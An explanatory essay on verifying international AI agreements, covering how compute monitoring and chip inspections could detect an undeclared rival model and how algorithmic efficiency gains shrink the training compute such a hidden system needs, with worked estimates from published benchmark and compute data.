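# How algorithmic efficiency gains shrink the compute needed for an undeclared rival AI system

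## Why inspectors look for hidden AI systems through their computing power

Verification is the part of an arms control agreement in which each party checks that the others are keeping to it. In recent years researchers have worked out how rival states, usually with the United States and China in mind, could do the same for advanced AI. In a simple arrangement, each side opens one AI model, the declared model, to the other's inspectors, who test it and examine how its developer trained it. But either side might also be training a hidden system, a second model that is just as capable but is trained somewhere else, outside the agreement.

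Examining a declared model, however thoroughly, cannot show whether a hidden system exists. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which later proposals build on, acknowledges that companies could publish records of their large training runs without proving that they had trained nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, adds that a verifier could have a perfect set of tests and still not know about the models that most need testing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes fitting AI chips with tamper-resistant monitoring devices as a partial solution. If inspectors could match every publicly available model to a training run they had verified, they could infer that a large unverified run was unlikely. But this inference only covers models that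 someone publishes, and the paper acknowledges that checks on chosen data centres don't reveal what happens in the others.

Baker and colleagues say inspectors must confirm both that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or in facilities inspectors don't know about. A party that wants to cheat will choose the route where it least expects to be caught, so the regime is about as strong as its weakest part.

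### What training takes

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training is the computation that sets them. The developer runs huge quantities of text through the model and adjusts the weights a little after each batch. Post-training follows this first stage and includes fine-tuning on narrower material and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards successful attempts. Inference is running the finished model.

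A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Facilities are usually compared in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, whatever hardware supplies it. Shavit puts the H100's speed at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per day. At that speed, nineteen H100s could have trained Chinchilla, a 2022 language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, in a year. A projected successor at 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 4,000 H100s for the same time.

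Those conversions assume that chips always run at their rated speed, but in real training they run slower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses 40% of rated speed as an illustration. At that speed, the same run would need 10,000 chips instead of 4,000. The conversions also cover only the main training run. Failed experiments and post-training take additional compute, and anyone quoting a figure for training compute has to say whether it includes them.

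Running a frontier model takes far less hardware than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that training may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running the model may need only a single cluster of a few chips. Once the weights exist, their owner can also copy them without leaving a trace for inspectors to follow. Training is therefore the inspectors' best chance to notice a hidden system, and possibly their only good one.

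### Counting chips

A developer also needs data, algorithms, researchers and electricity, and in principle inspectors could try to account for any of these. Baker and colleagues explain why they settle on compute. Algorithms and data fit on a few storage drives, and electricity has so many other uses that accounting for it would mean prying into the whole economy. AI chips are bulky enough to find and specialised enough to mean something. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make compute workable as a signal:

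- Large training runs often take thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, and outsiders can detect that.
- Suppliers can withhold chips from a buyer, which is much harder to do with data or algorithms.
- Regulators can measure computing power and report it as a number.
- A handful of firms control key steps of the supply chain. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that make cutting-edge AI chips.

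Shavit based an inspection procedure on these properties. Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, would save a fingerprint of the model weights in the chip's memory at random moments. The chip's owner would keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. A consortium of governments would track each chip from factory to buyer and keep a directory of owners. Inspectors would pick chips from the directory at random, read the fingerprints and ask the owners for the matching transcripts. To check a transcript, they would repeat short stretches of the training on a cluster that both sides trust and see whether they got roughly the same weights. Other researchers had already found ways to fool the method Shavit adapted for this last step, and he left a secure version as an open problem.

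The number of chips to inspect follows from a short calculation. Say the forbidden run takes H FLOP, each chip does a FLOP per day, the run lasts T days and the party owns C chips. The run then occupies at least H/(aT) chips, and a chip drawn at random took part with probability H/(aTC). If chips save f fingerprints a day on average, a participating chip holds at least one with probability 1 − e^(−fT). Multiply the two probabilities to get q, the chance that a single inspection exposes the run. If inspectors draw one sample over the length of the run and want to catch it with probability p, they need s inspections, where

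s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

Shavit calculates that detecting a training run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 60 inspections a year, assuming a party with 100,000 chips, a 30-day run and a 90% chance of detection. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 770, and one the size of Chinchilla's about 13,000. He estimates that about 232 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency employs, could watch for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP across ten million chips worldwide. But better algorithms reduce the size of the run needed, and the number of inspections rises quickly as runs get smaller.

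The calculation also covers only chips in the directory. Manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips before anyone proposed a directory, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to locate them. Shavit says these chips, together with slower training on ordinary hardware, set a lower bound on the size of training run his system can detect.

Later proposals assume a tougher opponent. Scher and Thiergart consider states willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. They want inspectors to track chips from the factory onward rather than rely on finding secret data centres, since a state could probably hide several modest clusters and train one model across all of them. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, from security features in the chips to whistleblowers and intelligence services, so that if one fails,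 the others can still work. They cover only activity that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, because a lower threshold would intrude on ordinary computing. They note that frontier development was already nearing hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, far above this threshold.

### The shrinking run

All of these schemes depend on capable models needing a great deal of compute, and that amount falls each year. As researchers find better training methods and data, smaller training runs can produce the same capability. The efficiency rate is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls in a year. Scher and Thiergart use a rate of about 3x and give the example of a model that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would require only about 1,000 in 2024 (closer to 1,100, since two years at 3x is a factor of nine). The example assumes the same chip in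 both years. Newer chips do more operations per second, so a developer using them would need even fewer.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitoring must expand over time, or start out broad, to catch training to a given level of capability. How fast it must expand depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, for which Barnett cites published estimates from 3x to 60x a year. At 60x, a training run that needs 10,000 H100s would fit on three after two years.

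Three amounts of compute are easy to confuse. The compute threshold is the amount above which an agreement requires a party to report a training run, accept monitoring of it or refrain from it. Negotiators set this threshold and can amend it. The detection floor is the amount of compute in the smallest undeclared facility that inspectors can expect to find. It depends on how many chips have escaped tracking and how much access the inspectors have. The third amount is the compute a hidden system needs to match a declared one. It depends on the state of AI research rather than on anyone's decision, and it falls even if the parties never negotiate.

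Some invented numbers show how the legal limit, the detection floor and the compute needed for a rival system can differ. Suppose an agreement bans undeclared training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and inspectors can count on finding any secret cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents or more. At 40% of rated speed, a cluster that size does about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. A party with a cluster just under that floor could exceed the limit roughly sixfold and have a fair chance of not being caught. Now suppose that matching the declared model takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Doing that within a year would take nearly five times the compute available at the floor. That ratio is the margin, and while it stays well above one, inspectors have reason to be calm. After two years of efficiency gains at 3x a year, the matching system needs only 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run is still illegal, but inspectors with the same detection ability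 can no longer expect to find it.

Barnett describes two problems that efficiency gains cause. First, dangerous models may come to need less compute than the threshold, so that a developer can train them lawfully in a monitored data centre. Governments can respond by lowering the threshold. Second, dangerous models may come to fit on small clusters that nobody monitors, and a lower threshold doesn't help with those unless inspectors also get better at finding them. Even on chips they already track, inspectors can't be sure of detecting every forbidden run. Shavit's sampling guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold, because fingerprints from the permitted first part of a run don't prove a violation when the owner could have stopped there.

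### Matching and leading

"Algorithmic progress" covers two things, and a verifier who uses a published rate has to know which one it measures. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the gain in the best capability achievable with a given amount of compute. The same discoveries contribute to both. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes them as two shifts of one curve, which plots performance against investment in compute. Better methods shift the curve left, so a given performance requires less investment (the "access effect"), and up, so a given investment yields better performance (the "performance effect"). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) made the same distinction for data.

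The 2023 paper considers developers with different budgets. The richest reaches a given capability first. As methods improve, a developer with a moderate budget reaches it too, but by then the richest has something better. Much of the optimism about compute monitoring comes from focusing on the richest developer. Shavit expects the training runs of greatest concern to be near the frontier, and expects those runs to remain detectable with few inspections for the foreseeable future. Scher and Thiergart likewise allow that watching the actors with the most compute may be enough if an agreement covers only the highest capabilities at a given time.

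That optimism does not apply to a hidden system that only has to match the declared model. Its builders are in the position of the developer with the moderate budget, because they are aiming at a capability that already exists. The verifier therefore needs to know how fast catch-up progress reduces the compute required for that capability. Rapid frontier progress elsewhere does not reassure a state that agreed to hold its own model at a fixed level and wants to know whether its rival did the same.

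If the agreement caps capabilities, a hidden project has a fixed target, and every year of catch-up progress reduces the compute it needs to reach that target. If the parties may keep improving their declared models, a hidden project that stays below the detection floor will trail them by some interval, called the lag. Baker and colleagues think that keeping a specific capability out of reach indefinitely is probably unviable. They think verification can be used to oversee the newest capabilities, so that governments understand them and prepare defences before they spread.

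The verifier starts with the training compute needed today to match the declared model, then divides it by the annual efficiency factor once for each year that passes. This estimate may be too low, because a small secret project may not get all the efficiency gains that large open laboratories do. It may also be too high, since the project could save compute by training on the declared model's outputs (distillation). After adjusting for both, the verifier converts the estimate into chips, megawatts and building size, and compares the resulting facility with the smallest one inspectors could detect (the detection floor).

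## Estimating how much compute a matching system needs today

Inspectors have to estimate how much training compute a rival would need today to match the declared model, because nobody publishes that figure. They have to define a match, find the models that meet the definition, and work out how much compute each one took to train.

### What counts as a match

The simplest test is an equal score on a broad index. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models and the hardware behind them, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number per model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula. On a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α, a model with capability C should score

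1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope controls how fast scores climb as capability rises. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 is at 150. On ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark with a difficulty (D) of 145.4 and a slope (α) of 0.21, a model at 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%. In that range, a half-point difference in capability changes the expected score by only two or three percentage points.

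Scores are comparable only within one edition of an index. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs a competing index, scored the Chinese model Kimi K3 at 57 in July 2026, behind only two other models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an older and weaker model, scored 65.9 on the December 2025 edition, so comparing the two scores directly would rank it above Kimi K3.

The parties to an agreement may also care less about overall ability than about the few tasks that give a state power, such as breaking into computer networks. A model that leads overall can trail on a specific task. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index in September 2026, by 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. Results can also differ within a single field. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese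 open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights), performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on longer exercises. If Opus 4.6 were the declared model, GLM-5.2 would match it on the narrow tasks but not on the longer exercises. CAISI, the institute's US counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models.

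The choice of definition can raise or lower the compute estimate. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field, so a hidden system built for one purpose might need less compute than the index implies. Developers who tune their models to benchmarks can cause the opposite error. Epoch sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, and nearly all the models known to have used little compute are open-weight. Some of those models may be worse than their scores suggest, in which case a true match would take more compute. Even a top ECI score guarantees little about practical work. Epoch AI's *Publications* include a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's office, and none of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

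The task-based definition is better for inspectors when an agreement names the abilities it is meant to limit. But Epoch lists training compute alongside general ECI scores, and no comparable figures exist for cyber ability. A worked estimate therefore has to start from the general index and treat the answer as rough.

### How to estimate a training run

When a developer publishes the size of the model and of its training data, the sum is short. Call the number of weights, or parameters, N, and the number of tokens (chunks of text, usually a word or part of one) D. Then

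training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the token through the model and four to calculate how to adjust the weights. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so its training took about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the estimate. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, so counting all of them would inflate the estimate more than tenfold.

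The other direct method multiplies the number of chips by training time, rated speed and utilisation, which is the fraction of rated speed the chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours. At 40% utilisation, that comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch's usual figure for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would require utilisation of about 56%.

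Reinforcement learning widens the range, because the model spends much of that stage generating answers, which leaves more of the chips' capacity idle. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% utilisation for the first stage of training on the Chinese companies' chips and no more than 20% for reinforcement learning. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on this stage for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. If half of Grok 4's chip-hours went on reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the other half ran at 40%, the total would be only 2.2 × 10²⁶. The chip-hours are also uncertain, because Epoch estimated them from what it knew about Grok 3 and from xAI's public statements, which Epoch describes as often vague.

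Developers of closed models usually publish neither set of inputs, so Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores instead. It fits a curve of score against compute for models with known compute, then reads off the compute that corresponds to a closed model's score. In tests on held-out models, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP but which the method put at 4.6 × 10²⁴. This is the worst kind of error for a verifier, because the method assumes ordinary efficiency and so overstates the compute behind unusually efficient models, which are the ones that show how little a rival might need. Epoch doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

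Different methods can give very different estimates of training compute, as they do for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Epoch AI estimated 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the model's benchmark scores. In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used satellite images and other evidence to estimate that the training cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and ran for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, the low ends of those ranges give about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high ends about 5.7 × 10²⁶, which is between two and nine times the estimate from benchmark scores.

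There is even less evidence for the strongest models of late 2026. Epoch's table of ECI scores has no compute figure for any closed model released in 2026, and in July Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. OpenAI's chip fleet can be used to estimate a rough ceiling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that about half its compute that year went to research and training. Half of that fleet, running for a year at 40% utilisation, would do about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If a tenth went to the runs that produced released models, as Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI in 2024, those runs would total about 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI's fleet has grown since, so this figure is only a guide to scale.

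Inspectors working under an agreement could estimate the declared model's training compute more accurately than Epoch can, because they could see the model's size and check its training records. But a rival might need less compute than that today if algorithms have improved since the declared model was trained.

### Why the declared model's own compute misleads

A developer trains with the methods, budget and deadline it has, and may use far more compute than the result required. An Epoch AI essay on software progress notes that GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 about a month later with around a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. According to the essay, the gap is unlikely to reflect real progress. More likely, Grok 4 used more compute than it needed to reach its level. Transformer's *Where have the really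 big AI models gone?* similarly notes that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models, although xAI had trained it on more data.

Using scores and compute estimates from a single edition of Epoch AI's table makes the comparison easier. The bracketed ranges are Epoch's uncertainty intervals for the scores.

| Model | Released | ECI | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence in the compute figure |
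|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.1 (144.7–153.7) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.0 (141.9–151.9) | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 (147.3–156.3) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 (143.0–151.6) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.6 (143.6–152.7) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
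| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.4 (145.5–154.7) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.7 (146.9–156.9) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Likely |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored half a point below Grok 4, well inside the uncertainty, on about 1/120 of the compute. V3.2-Exp, an experimental version released two months earlier, used slightly less, about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a match must score at least as high as Grok 4, the model to use is Kimi K2.5, which took 1/86 of Grok 4's compute. The five months of better methods between Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 can't explain most of the gap in compute, because Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, released about two weeks after Grok 4, scored two points lower than Grok 4 on about a hundredth of the compute.

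The right starting figure is the least compute known to have reached the declared model's level, no matter who did the training. For Grok 4's level, that is roughly 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Starting from the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 itself would be a serious mistake. A hidden cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation would need nearly eight years to repeat that training, so inspectors might reasonably dismiss the possibility that it could produce a matching system. The same cluster could do 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 24 days. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, the difference between the two starting figures amounts to more than four years of progress.

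Compute estimates are noisy, so anyone who always picks the lowest will tend to pick one that is too low by chance. Here the risk looks modest, since models from three separate Chinese developers cluster between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even if Grok 4 took only 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, DeepSeek-V3.2 would still have needed only about a fiftieth as much. An inspector worried about benchmark tuning can require a model to score a few points above the one it is meant to match. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, scores 2.6 points above Grok 4 and took about a fiftieth of its compute.

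The figures can also be too low, because they usually leave out the compute used for any larger model whose outputs went into the training data. A hidden project may or may not be able to make the same saving. The figures can be too high if closed laboratories have more efficient training methods that outsiders have never seen, so the lowest known compute requirement can be well above the true minimum.

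This method cannot yet estimate the compute needed to match a declared model at the very top of the index. The most capable model in the table with a compute figure is GPT-5, at 150, but GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by September 2026. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how little compute is needed to reach that level. Inspectors could use the declared model's own compute as a provisional upper limit, but they should expect the true requirement to be lower, perhaps by a large factor, and revise the figure as soon as a model trained with less compute matches the declared model's score.

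### Compute beyond the final run

All these figures describe the final training run, which produces the released model. Developers spend much more than that developing the model before that run. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs with total spending on research and development compute for OpenAI in 2024 and for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

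| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The remainder paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training material that a model generates), tests of ideas before the main run and models that the companies never released. No one has a reliable breakdown. News reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch used $2 billion for that year's research and combined it with training into the $5 billion total because it couldn't tell how OpenAI separated the two categories. The MiniMax share is also uncertain. About 40% of the company's estimated training compute went to a single video model. Without MiniMax's video models, the share drops to around 12%,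 which Denain and Wu treat as a lower bound.

Reinforcement learning is part of the final training run, but estimates can miss it because developers publish little about post-training compute. This omission mattered little when most language models took about 100 times as much compute for the first stage of training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Reasoning models raised post-training's share, and Epoch estimates that the new techniques cut the first-stage compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. This let OpenAI train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and still beat it on many tasks. OpenAI's total compute use probably rose, though, because its projected spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A verifier who looked only at final runs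 would have seen a fall instead.

The shares give a rough multiplier for the whole programme, from 4.4 at MiniMax to 10.4 at OpenAI. They are shares of spending, and experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so the multiplier in FLOP would be smaller. But spending is the better guide for an inspector looking for a facility, who cares how many chips a programme ties up and for how long, because a company pays for its chips whether or not they are busy. If DeepSeek-V3.2's final run would occupy the 5,000-chip cluster for 24 days, a whole programme at these multipliers would occupy it for three and a half to eight months. At 25% utilisation, the middle of the range that Denain and Wu assume, it would take about six to thirteen months.

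A secret project might not have to repeat all of that experimentation. Denain and Wu expect followers to skip much of it, since they can learn from publications and rumours, study a leading model's behaviour, train on its outputs or gain confidence from knowing that the goal is reachable. Their evidence for this is weak. It covers only three companies, and MiniMax's higher share fits the idea while Z.ai's doesn't.

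A party to an inspection agreement may have a larger advantage than either of those companies. If it built the declared model, it has already run the failed experiments and knows which settings work at full size. It also has the code and the data, including any synthetic data. It could repeat the training with little more compute than the final run needs, plus some allowance for breakdowns. It would still have to repeat reinforcement learning, because that stage changes the new model's weights.

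The advantage shrinks when the party's own training recipe is inefficient. A developer that had only trained a model like Grok 4 would know how to reach that level with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To reach it with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have to adopt someone else's methods and run experiments again, some of them large. The essay on software progress quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A party trying to match a more advanced rival's declared model faces the same difficulty, unless the rival's methods have leaked or the agreement reveals them.

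Inspectors therefore need two starting figures. A party that already has an efficient recipe needs about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match Grok 4 today. Inspectors should allow up to ten times as much chip time for a party that must develop the recipe in secret.

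## Choosing the rate at which the required compute falls

In December 2025 DeepSeek-V3.2 came within half a point of Grok 4 using about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of compute. A developer matching that level a year later should need less, but published estimates of the yearly reduction differ by more than a factor of ten. If the required compute falls 3x a year, the run would take 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 110 H100s could do in a year at 40% of rated speed. If it falls 60x, the run would take 7 × 10²² FLOP, which six H100s could do in the same time at the same speed.

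Researchers estimate how fast the required compute falls in two main ways. They can fit an equation linking capability to compute and release date to many models, then calculate the rate from it. Or they can pick one level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a trend line to them. Both methods require a capability score, a release date and a compute estimate for every model, and the compute estimate is often missing.

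### Equations fitted to many models

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the figure that most later work quotes, about 3x a year. The paper collected results for more than 400 language models on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two collections of ordinary text long used as tests. About 231 of the models, from 2012 to 2023, had enough information to use. The paper scored each model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token.

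They started from a known formula for how the loss L falls as a model gets more parameters N and more training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and the other letters are constants. They then assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data. A model from year Y behaves as if it had N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) parameters, where Y₀ is a reference year and g is a growth rate, and its effective data grow in the same way at a separate rate h. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at g + h, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2/(g + h) years.

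Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of this equation and chose one that predicted held-out models well. It gave an estimated halving time for required compute of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means required compute falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) bases its range of 2x to 6x on this estimate.

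That range is narrow only if one trusts the chosen equation. When Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best versions, the interval for the halving time ran from 1.5 to 17.6 months, which corresponds to efficiency gains of 256x to 1.6x a year. Anson Ho, the lead author, later reported in an Epoch AI essay that updated data gave an interval from 1.5x to 64x around the same central figure. He also reported an objection from the economist Parker Whitfill, that the equation treats all laboratories as having equally good methods and data at any given date, although some are plainly ahead. Whitfill argued that this could bias the result substantially in either direction, and that progress might be as much as nine times slower than the paper found.

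The study also leaves out much of what a hidden project would use. It covers only the first stage of training, so it misses every gain from post-training, and its data end before reasoning models appeared.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced the loss with a measure of capability. They combined 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index but a different scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

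C = k log F + b.

Here k is the capability that extra compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family. Meta used one recipe for each generation, so differences in score within it should come from compute alone. The average was k = 0.168. With k in hand, they calculated b for the leading models of each date and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. When b rises by that much, F can fall by a factor of e^(0.297/k) without any loss of capability, so the annual rate is

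e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6x.

The estimated rate depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. A small k means that compute does little for capability, so the equation attributes more of the observed improvement to software. Taken separately, the three Llama generations give rates of 5x, 4x and 20x a year, with intervals that together run from 1x to 50x. The 20x comes from Llama 3.1, which has the smallest k. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

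They also fitted the same equation in other ways. Estimating k from every model with a compute figure gave only 2.7x a year (1.1x to 6.5x). They expect this to be too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the fit attributes some of the effect of better methods to compute. A single regression on compute and date together gave 20x a year (7x to 40x), but it also separates the two effects poorly.

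Their headline figure of 6x follows the most capable models of each date, which may use compute wastefully. One of their variants instead follows the models with the highest b, the ones that got the most from their compute, and gives 9x (3x to 40x). This variant suits inspectors better because a hidden project would want to copy those models, and the starting figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP comes from models like them.

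All these versions assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects this assumption because past gains have been proportionally greater in large runs.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a measure closer to practical work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues worked out how much of that growth came from rising compute and counted the rest as better software:

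software growth = (horizon growth ÷ elasticity) − compute growth.

The growth rates are in natural logarithms. The elasticity is the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute grows by 1% and the methods stay the same. The estimate from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families is 0.454.

In round numbers, doubling every seven months is a continuous growth rate of 1.19 a year, and dividing that by the elasticity of 0.454 gives 2.62. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts growth in training compute for the largest runs at about 4x a year, which would account for ln 4, or 1.39. The remaining 1.23 is a software gain of e^1.23, or 3.4x a year. Whitfill and colleagues' own inputs gave 3.5x, with a 95% interval from about 2x to 37x. This calculation is sensitive to the elasticity, which was estimated from only two families. An elasticity of 0.35 would have raised the 3.4x to more than 7x. But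 Whitfill and colleagues' result includes some post-training gains and measures progress on tasks that people would pay for.

### Lines through the cheapest models

Fitting a trend line takes fewer assumptions. An analyst chooses a capability level, finds the first model with a known compute figure to reach it, and keeps each later model that reaches it with less compute than any before. The analyst then plots the logarithm of compute against release date, fits a straight line, and converts its slope into an annual factor.

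Ho and colleagues used this method in 2025 to check their 6x estimate. Across ten overlapping bands of capability, the compute requirement fell by 2x to 400x a year, with a median of 10x. They considered the method unreliable and put it in an appendix.

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher, who works there on AI governance. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart, his co-author on a paper on verification, had used a rate of 3x a year. For the new analysis, Scher combined Epoch's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis index for models released from March 2023 to September 2025. He drew a line for every fifth point on the index where there were at least two models, which gave him twelve lines. He thought this analysis deserved more weight, partly because it drew on more models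 than the 12 behind k.

At 30 points, for example, the line runs through five models released between 24 December 2024 and 10 September 2025. It falls a little more than sevenfold in those 260 days, equivalent to 17x per year.

At 60 points there are only two models, so the calculation is easy to take apart by hand. Scher's slope is 5.7x a year. The two models came out 55 days apart, so the actual fall in compute was

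5.7^(55/365) ≈ 1.3.

The later model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, used an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which puts the earlier one at about 4.9 × 10²⁴. If the true figure for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp were 1.3 times higher, there would be no progress, and if it were 1.3 times lower, the annual rate would be 32x. Compute estimates are often off by more than a factor of 1.3, and Scher sensibly gave this level no weight in his average.

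He combines the levels into two headline figures, a median slope of 16x a year and a weighted mean of 57x a year. He chose the weights by judgement. The 45-point level contributes about 30% of the weighted mean because its slope is roughly 30,000x a year. Without that level, the same weights give 25x.

Scher also checked the trend against two models from one developer, Alibaba. He estimates that Qwen2.5-72B took 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including a 10% allowance for post-training. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and scored higher. That is an elevenfold reduction in compute, equivalent to about 46x a year (11^(12/7.5)). This comparison doesn't depend on another company's inefficient first model, but it is only one pair, and Scher picked it.

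### Objections to the fast rates

A critic of the analysis argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B were largely responsible for the result. Their developers were widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If a line starts at such a model, its slope includes that model's waste as well as any later progress. When Scher removed both models, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted mean fell from 57x to 44x. The critic accepted that the claim was wrong but noted that this was a large drop from removing only two models.

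The 45-point level shows the problem. Grok 3 is the first model on the line, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level on much less compute. AI training did not improve that much in a week. But removing Grok 3 still leaves a slope of more than 3,000x a year, so Grok 3 can't be the whole explanation. Missing data may be part of it. OpenAI's o1 probably reached this level first, on less compute than Grok 3, but the analysis excludes it because there is no good estimate of its compute.

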